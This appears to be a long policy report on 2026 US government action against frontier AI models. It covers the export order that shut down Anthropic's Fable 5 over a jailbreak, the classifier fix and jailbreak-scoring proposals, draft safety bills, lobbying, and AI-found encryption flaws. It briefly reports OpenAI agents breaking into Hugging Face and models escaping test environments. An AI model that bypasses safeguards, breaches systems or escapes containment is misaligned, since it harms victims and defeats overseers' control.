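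The complaint about the executive order is weak, because the agencies had not yet written the procedure, so there was little to honour. Officials had more reason to be alarmed by Anthropic's own publicity. The company had spent two months warning about what Mythos Preview could do, then sold the public a model of the same class and relied on safeguards to contain it. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that companies should expect a government to believe them if they describe their product "as a munition in every press release".

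The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. The choice of partners probably mattered more. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

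This fits the one reason Lutnick gave. He warned in his letter that the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but he didn't explain how.

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the same act lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching foreign military intelligence.

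Commerce uses these powers by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, with no draft or public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The government does not publish these letters, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. They usually concern one company's dealings with particular customers, so publication could reveal business secrets or warn a suspect buyer. The 2018 law also protects information about licence applications from freedom of information requests. These are good reasons for secrecy about a chip sale, but they hardly apply to a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The public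 learned of this letter because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published a copy four days later.

For the order to cover an ordinary foreign customer of Fable 5, Commerce has to be right about all of the following:

1. An AI model is "technology" under the export rules, which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item.
2. A company that lets someone use the model over the internet has released that technology to them.
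3. The risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

All three claims were new. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule that May.

The claim about internet use is the hardest to defend. A customer in Canada sends Fable some text and gets text back, and the weights never leave the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

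Commerce could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because showing an ordinary program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules, even though a skilled person can work out the source code from it.

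Rozenshtein considered a narrower theory, under which certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop them, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts.

The order was easier to justify when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But it risked shutting out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

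The order's worldwide scope is another weakness, because the military intelligence regulation applies only to listed countries, which do not include Britain and Canada. Legal scholars disagreed about the order as a whole. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for it was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

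### What appeal a company has

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but the State, Defense and Energy departments review these applications, and the Defense Department was fighting the company in court. Commerce's regulations also allow an appeal to the under secretary who runs the export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, but he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his boss.

Companies have limited recourse in court. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what Congress allowed. But in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a challenger making the second argument must show a clear violation of a specific legal limit.

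A customer sued before Anthropic did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable's output might be protected as "informational materials". Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the new reading of the law. Commerce could avoid a ruling the same way next time, since lawsuits rarely finish in the few weeks it takes for a shutdown to ruin a product launch.

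### Who negotiated for Anthropic

Amodei reportedly spent the first weekend on the phone, trying to persuade officials to reverse the order. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, spoke several times to Lutnick and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. By Sunday senior technical staff had arrived in Washington. The software blogger Willison (2026), drawing on an Axios report, wrote that Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini were due at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Graham leads the Frontier Red Team and once advised the British prime minister's office on technology policy, Orr heads Safeguards, and Carlini is a researcher.

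Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, also became more involved as the discussions grew more technical, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One of its sources valued Brown because he could go through a model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The source denied that anyone had replaced Amodei. Still, Lutnick addressed the first letter to Amodei and the two that eased the restrictions to Brown. The role of Tarun Chhabra's national security policy team is not documented. In this crisis the company relied heavily on people who could explain the safeguards without help, work that its job adverts for policy roles assign to other departments.

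The talks were deadlocked by 16 June. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

Lutnick then lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could check who would get it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order for both models, and Anthropic restored public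 access to Fable 5 the next day.

### The new safeguard and the promises

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

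CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, and readers could not check its summary against the tests because officials had told CAISI that month to pause its public reports. If the summary is right, the order is harder to justify, because CAISI's praise covered the safeguards in place on 12 June. Strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap, but officials could have asked Anthropic to close it while the rest of the service stayed up, and they say they did ask and that Amodei refused.

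In return for the models' release, the government obtained promises about future ones. Anthropic published four commitments:

- **Early access.** Officials will get major new models and their safeguards before release, with Anthropic's technical staff to help test them.
- **Warnings.** The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes for testing.
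- **Resources.** It will set up teams for joint research with government and give it computing power for testing.
- **Common standards.** It will help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would reflect how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. If the two sides had agreed on a scale by June, they could at least have judged the technique by the same criteria.

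Anthropic may have made commitments beyond those published. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", and the specific terms remain undisclosed. A developer that has made undisclosed commitments to a department that can shut down its product has a strong reason to agree to later requests.

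### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

The suspicion is reasonable after the dispute with the Pentagon. A judge later called the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Hegseth celebrated the export order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Commerce issued the order to Anthropic alone, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

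But the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company did badly. Other companies also raised the alarm, and the NSA was worried about who was getting Mythos. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026), though he had attacked Anthropic for months and is not a neutral witness. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would also have had little reason to lift the order after 18 days, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

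Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and it agreed. Anthropic had received a legal order with criminal penalties, but officials say it had first refused a request. The government may therefore have treated the companies differently because they responded differently, though OpenAI had already seen the order against Anthropic when it agreed.

The evidence suggests that the order came from distrust of Anthropic more than from a plan to punish it. Officials had a real security concern, but they already thought badly of the company and quickly used the harshest tool available. Lutnick's later comments also fit this explanation. In September he told Axios "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

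### The power to stop a release

The government took a leading model off the market about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. It used existing export control law and didn't need a new licensing law. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the administration.

In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was required. The lack of review could be a legal problem, because the 2018 law's section on emerging technologies applies to technologies that agencies have identified together, although they may already have done so for AI.

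Kessler also told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path set out in the June executive order. This comes close to saying that the voluntary system is compulsory.

Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. House members had already asked Lutnick about the new use of export law in an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

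On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Commerce could have moved towards such a process without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggested that it publish a temporary entry on its control list, so that every developer would know which abilities cause concern. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government also lacks proportionate remedies. Such a remedy might require a developer to block hacking requests for a week while testers check a fix, but leave the model available for everything else.

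### Users and governments abroad

Companies that had built Fable into their products lost access to it in the middle of their work. Some may not have known they depended on it, because their software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out this risk to clients. Even an American company that could restore access for its American staff would have had to keep its foreign employees from using the model.

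The original order did not exempt allied governments. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Amodei sat next to Macron and urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI a few weeks later, called it "cartoonish" to bar Britain from America's best models while favouring the export of advanced chips to China.

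Defenders in allied countries also waited longer for Mythos 5, the more powerful version, which American companies were already using to find flaws in their software. The organisations cleared for it on 26 June were American, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the government when it announced the end of the controls.

Some observers thought Europeans were reading too much into the episode. Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might have been a legitimate or disproportionate security measure, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. This seems right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But it is less reassuring to a hospital or ministry, which loses the service whatever the reason.

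*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe eventually paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries can do the same with frontier AI, because training a leading model costs too much and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. The paper therefore recommends cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and models that countries can download and run themselves.

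Downloadable models cannot be suddenly withdrawn, but the best ones are Chinese and still weaker at cybersecurity work. In July the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test of one of them, Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Another test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to exploit a flaw to run its own code, while the best closed models did so with about 20. At least in the summer of 2026, a government that switched to Kimi K3 to avoid depending on Washington would have had a noticeably worse tool for finding flaws in its own systems.

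## Draft laws and lobbying in Congress

In June 2026, on the night it switched off Fable 5, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. By October the company had drafted such a law and was privately showing it to congressional offices. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Many safety advocates were dismayed because the draft would make it hard for any official to stop a dangerous model.

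### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies and their models for catastrophic risk. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but they would not need a licence and could certify themselves. The developer could pay them if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

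Commerce could not then halt the model by itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe what it would have to do:

1. Show that the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
2. Show that the harm is foreseeable and imminent, and would exceed $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
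3. Ask a federal court for an order, with a detailed case of its own, separate from anything the evaluator had said.
4. Persuade a judge who decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and who must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The numbers come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a large developer must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when government may act. The word "imminent" could restrict government even more. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as long as someone might use it for that purpose, but Commerce would rarely be able to prove that someone was about to do so.

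The draft also bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. If it had been law in June, Lutnick probably could not have used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. Based on the published evidence, the jailbreak Amazon reported would also have fallen far short of the draft's threshold.

The draft would preempt, or override, state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers. Hashim names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force, but state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

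### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on paying by result doesn't solve this, because an evaluator who fails a model still gets paid for that job, but the developer can hire someone else for the next one. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold.

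Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, criticised the draft's rigidity. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and with the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. Such rigidity is an odd choice for Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems may be able to build their own successors by 2027.

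Hashim found some improvements in Anthropic's draft over the main bill then before Congress, including good provisions on companies' own security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. The company had reasons for this fear after the Pentagon dispute and the export control order. In its commentary on an earlier bill, LawAI argued that the government's existing powers over models give companies too little due process, and that Congress should fix this as soon as possible.

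But a developer can have a fair hearing without a judge having to act first. Congress could let Commerce stop a model for a few days and require the department to defend the decision in court within that time. The developer would lose some sales if the decision was wrong, but under Anthropic's draft the public is exposed to the risk while Commerce prepares its case.

Anthropic's account of the bill changed as the criticism grew. A spokesperson first told Politico that the bill represented the company's Advanced AI Framework and said, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. On 7 December Amodei said he had not read the text. He said some congressional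 offices had asked for legislative language and his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

In the framework it published in June with its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic called for "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". The October text includes only a very narrow version of that authority. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic also wanted state rules left alone unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. A bill based on that proposal could meet this condition and still be weaker than what the states might pass next.

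Because of Cimino's role, federal affairs is the only department with a documented part in the matter. It is not known whether Tarun Chhabra's national security policy team drafted or reviewed the clauses on biological weapons and cyberattacks. If Amodei's account is right, the company's chief executive had not read a confidential text that went to Congress in its name, so the staff who write such documents have more influence than their job titles suggest.

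### From the June draft to the December bills

Congress had been drafting its own AI legislation since the spring. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, partly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, came out in June and would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

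They introduced a narrower version on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would divide developers into tiers, and anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though it would also give government an emergency power. The bill would override state law on only three functions.

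Pressure for stricter rules grew over the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other models got out of their test environments. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026).

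*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, a date Targeted News Service confirmed.

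| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public backers in Congress | None | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
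| Federal safety standards | None, and Commerce may not create any | None that bind | Approval required for each advanced model | Binding standards set by government |
| How government stops a model | Commerce must win a court order | A new Commerce regulator can block it | The regulator can withhold approval | The commerce secretary can block it, with emergency powers almost at once |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

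All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues wrote that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does under its nominally voluntary order. With licensing, developers would at least get a decision they could identify and contest, which they do not get now.

SAFE goes furthest, with evaluators testing a model before the company uses it internally as well as before release. This matters because some of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight, powers that would let it ban fully automated AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release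 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), violations would carry civil penalties and the bill is "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, those parts would apply from September 2028, and models have changed enormously in less time. The emergency power would cover part of that gap, but an official deciding whether to halt a model would still need evidence about it, and the evaluators who would supply that evidence depend on the provisions that start later.

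None of the bills is close to passing. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027, when Democrats take control. SAFE has one Republican backer, and Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. President Trump has rejected regulation that could help China overtake the United States, and he could veto any of the bills.

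Even so, the treatment of state law changed a lot in six months. Obernolte and Trahan started with a three-year freeze on state laws in June, but by December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. On this point, Anthropic's October draft was closer to the July bill than to the three main bills as they stood in December.

### What the companies asked for in public

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines each of the blueprint's provisions, which included evaluations, audits and conditions tied to government purchasing.

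In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement in which they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow or time the automation of AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors.

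The calls continued in the week the new bills appeared. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published proposals for how to measure capabilities if governments and companies want to control how fast they advance. Supporting standards in general is easier than supporting a particular bill, and SAFE gives both companies a specific proposal to accept or oppose. It would put government staff in the companies' offices and could limit how fast they improve their models.

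### Spending on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The table's figures for the two earlier quarters are calculated from the percentage increases POGO reported.

| Period | Combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |
|---|---|
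| July to September 2025 | About $4.7 million |
| April to June 2026 | About $6.1 million |
| July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million |
| January 2024 to September 2026 | About $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026 |

Lobbying spending by the three companies rose 22% in a quarter and nearly 60% in a year. Some of this money pays for lobbyists who argue against each other, because Nvidia sells chips and has fought export controls that Anthropic wants to tighten. The spending is also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion.

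The increase partly reflects the number of bills related to AI. Members had introduced at least 99 in this Congress, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, classed about half of them as aimed at reducing harm. Companies pay lobbyists whether they want a bill strengthened or weakened. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO noted that some of the companies favour more oversight.

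### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These thresholds date from 2025 and change with inflation every four years. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months.

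Registered companies file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, which is why POGO could publish its figures on 21 October. The report lists spending, subjects, agencies, lobbyists' names and often bill numbers, but not the company's position. If a filing lists the FRONTIER Act, readers can't tell from it whether the company wanted the audits strengthened or removed.

Much of the work described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's job adverts can stay out of these reports for several reasons:

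- **Time.** A policy specialist who spends one day in ten on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, however senior the officials they meet.
- **Who they talk to.** The act covers everyone who works for Congress but few career staff in the executive branch. When OpenAI's cyber evaluation lead settles the scope of a test with a CAISI scientist, that is not a lobbying contact.
- **Answers to requests.** Written information that an official has specifically asked for is exempt.
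- **Public statements.** Speeches, articles, published frameworks and testimony on the public record are exempt too.
- **State capitals.** Companies report state lobbying separately under each state's own rules, if it has them.

If congressional offices asked for the text of Anthropic's draft bill, as Amodei said, Anthropic could argue that sending it fell under the exemption for written answers and was not a lobbying contact. The argument would be weaker for offices that received the text without asking, and for any meeting at which Anthropic staff urged a member to introduce the bill. Anthropic files lobbying reports, so what it spent on the bill probably appears in its total. But the public could not have learned from a quarterly report that the bill existed or what its fourth step required of a judge.

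Companies' reported spending is also hard to compare, because the act lets a business calculate it with definitions from tax law. These include state lobbying and appeals to the public but cover fewer federal officials, so two companies that do identical work could report different sums.

### Elections and the presidential programme

Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules for AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, including large contributions from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman personally. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, so the public learned of the gift because Anthropic announced it. The two groups spend against each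 other, which contradicts Steinhauser's claim about where all the money goes.

Anthropic has also begun preparing for the 2028 presidential election. In October it advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement program" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*). The team will teach candidates of both parties about AI policy "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them, plan for the presidential transition, and manage the company's political funding. OpenAI was hiring a lead for its work with Congress at about the same time.

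Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, had never seen a company set up such a formal programme and saw it as an attempt to shape or prevent regulation. Katie Harbath, a tech policy adviser, thought Anthropic was building relationships with whoever will be in the White House in 2029. Both could be right. Candidates need to understand the technology, and few people can explain it better than its makers. But candidates who learn about AI policy from Anthropic will learn which problems Anthropic considers important, and the team teaching them also decides where the company's political money goes.

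### National security as an argument for lighter rules

Some scholars think that AI companies use fear of China to escape regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety rules because they believe this will keep their country ahead in AI and that being ahead will make it secure.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, asking for relief from state AI laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. It argued that burdensome state rules on American companies could benefit China. It made a similar case on copyright, saying that America would effectively lose the AI race if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not. Both requests, if granted, would also have saved OpenAI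 a lot of money and trouble.

Abiri argues that the bargain fails even on security grounds. He says a lead in AI does not last, citing the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He adds that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weak rules make it easier for anyone, including an adversary, to misuse American models. How long a lead appears to last depends on which tests one uses, however, and Kimi K3's hacking results suggest that it may last longer in the abilities that matter most to the NSA.

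*The LLM Mirage* (2026), by Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, makes a different criticism of the companies' influence. They argue that policymakers have come to treat national security risk as growing with the computing power used to train large language models. A military rival could do a lot of damage with a small, specialised system trained on the right data, and controls on the largest models would miss it. Since governments have never settled what "weaponising" AI means, they can also easily move a computing threshold when commercial priorities change.

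Kaplan's figures support part of Gupta and Reddie's criticism, because most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. But large general models can also be dangerous, as Mythos Preview showed, so a government would need to watch both specialised systems and frontier ones.

The companies can reply that they have also used security arguments to ask for more government control. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for government testing of models and tighter export controls on chips. It later supported California's SB 53, and in June 2026 it called for binding rules and a power to block models. OpenAI "openly advocated for the licensing of powerful frontier models" in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for these measures.

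Some of these requests cost the companies little, though. Chip controls mainly hurt Nvidia and the Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Support for a power to block models is a better test of sincerity, because that power could cost a developer billions, but Anthropic's October draft attached conditions that Commerce could seldom meet. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023 but asked for relief from state laws two years later. The evidence is consistent with companies sincerely worrying about the risks while still preferring rules they can comply with cheaply.

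### Whether the record shows regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that people make the accusation too easily. They asked for evidence that policy has repeatedly moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately worked to bring this about. Successful lobbying alone does not prove capture, because the company may have been right about the policy.

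Experts on AI policy expect companies to have this kind of influence. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Nine mentioned information management, which is a particular danger when the company knows more about a model than the official does. These are opinions about how influence works, and the interviews took place before the events of 2026.

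Anthropic's draft is good evidence that the company tried to shape policy, since it wrote rules for itself and circulated them in private. But the draft did not change policy. Critics forced a promise to rewrite it within days, and the bills that followed were stricter. The leak contributed a lot to that outcome. If the text had stayed confidential, a member of Congress might have introduced some of its clauses as their own, and few people would have known that they came from Anthropic.

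The evidence from state law is more mixed. CSIS found that states passed frontier AI laws that mirrored what companies already did, while stricter bills failed. This pattern is consistent with industry opposition, but also with legislators choosing requirements they knew companies could meet. Making companies' existing promises legally binding also prevents companies from quietly dropping them.

The evidence of industry influence is stronger for the executive branch, especially the shorter testing period in Executive Order 14409 and three developers' chance to comment on the unpublished framework. The former officials on the companies' staff may also have helped. But an administration controlled by the industry would not have blacklisted Anthropic or shut down its best models.

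Government decisions could still favour one company over another. Capture by a single developer would look like a series of decisions that helped it and hurt its competitors without a good security reason. OpenAI gained from Anthropic's break with the Pentagon but later had to restrict GPT-5.6, so the pattern is too inconsistent to show that OpenAI controls these decisions.

The evidence so far shows that companies have influenced particular terms, sometimes in secret, but it does not establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The United States also has no frontier AI regulator to capture yet. The three bills would create one, and it would depend on the industry for staff, technical knowledge and access to models. FRONTIER and MONITOR would also rely on outside verifiers, whose independence would depend heavily on who licenses them, who chooses them for each job and who pays them.

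## The cryptography findings reported to the NSA

While Congress was debating who should be able to stop a dangerous model, Anthropic and OpenAI privately told officials that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption. The public learned of this in early December 2026. The companies have confirmed the findings, but most of what is known about the NSA's response comes from unnamed sources, and the agency disputes reports that it asked for a pause in research.

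### What the models found

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Cryptographers usually can't prove that these problems are hard, but they trust them because capable people have failed to solve them for decades. An AI model that is better at mathematics than those people can therefore weaken encryption even if the software has no flaws.

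Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published a joint statement on 5 December saying that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any particular program, and have been there from the start. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers, because those rely on different mathematics. The companies also said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

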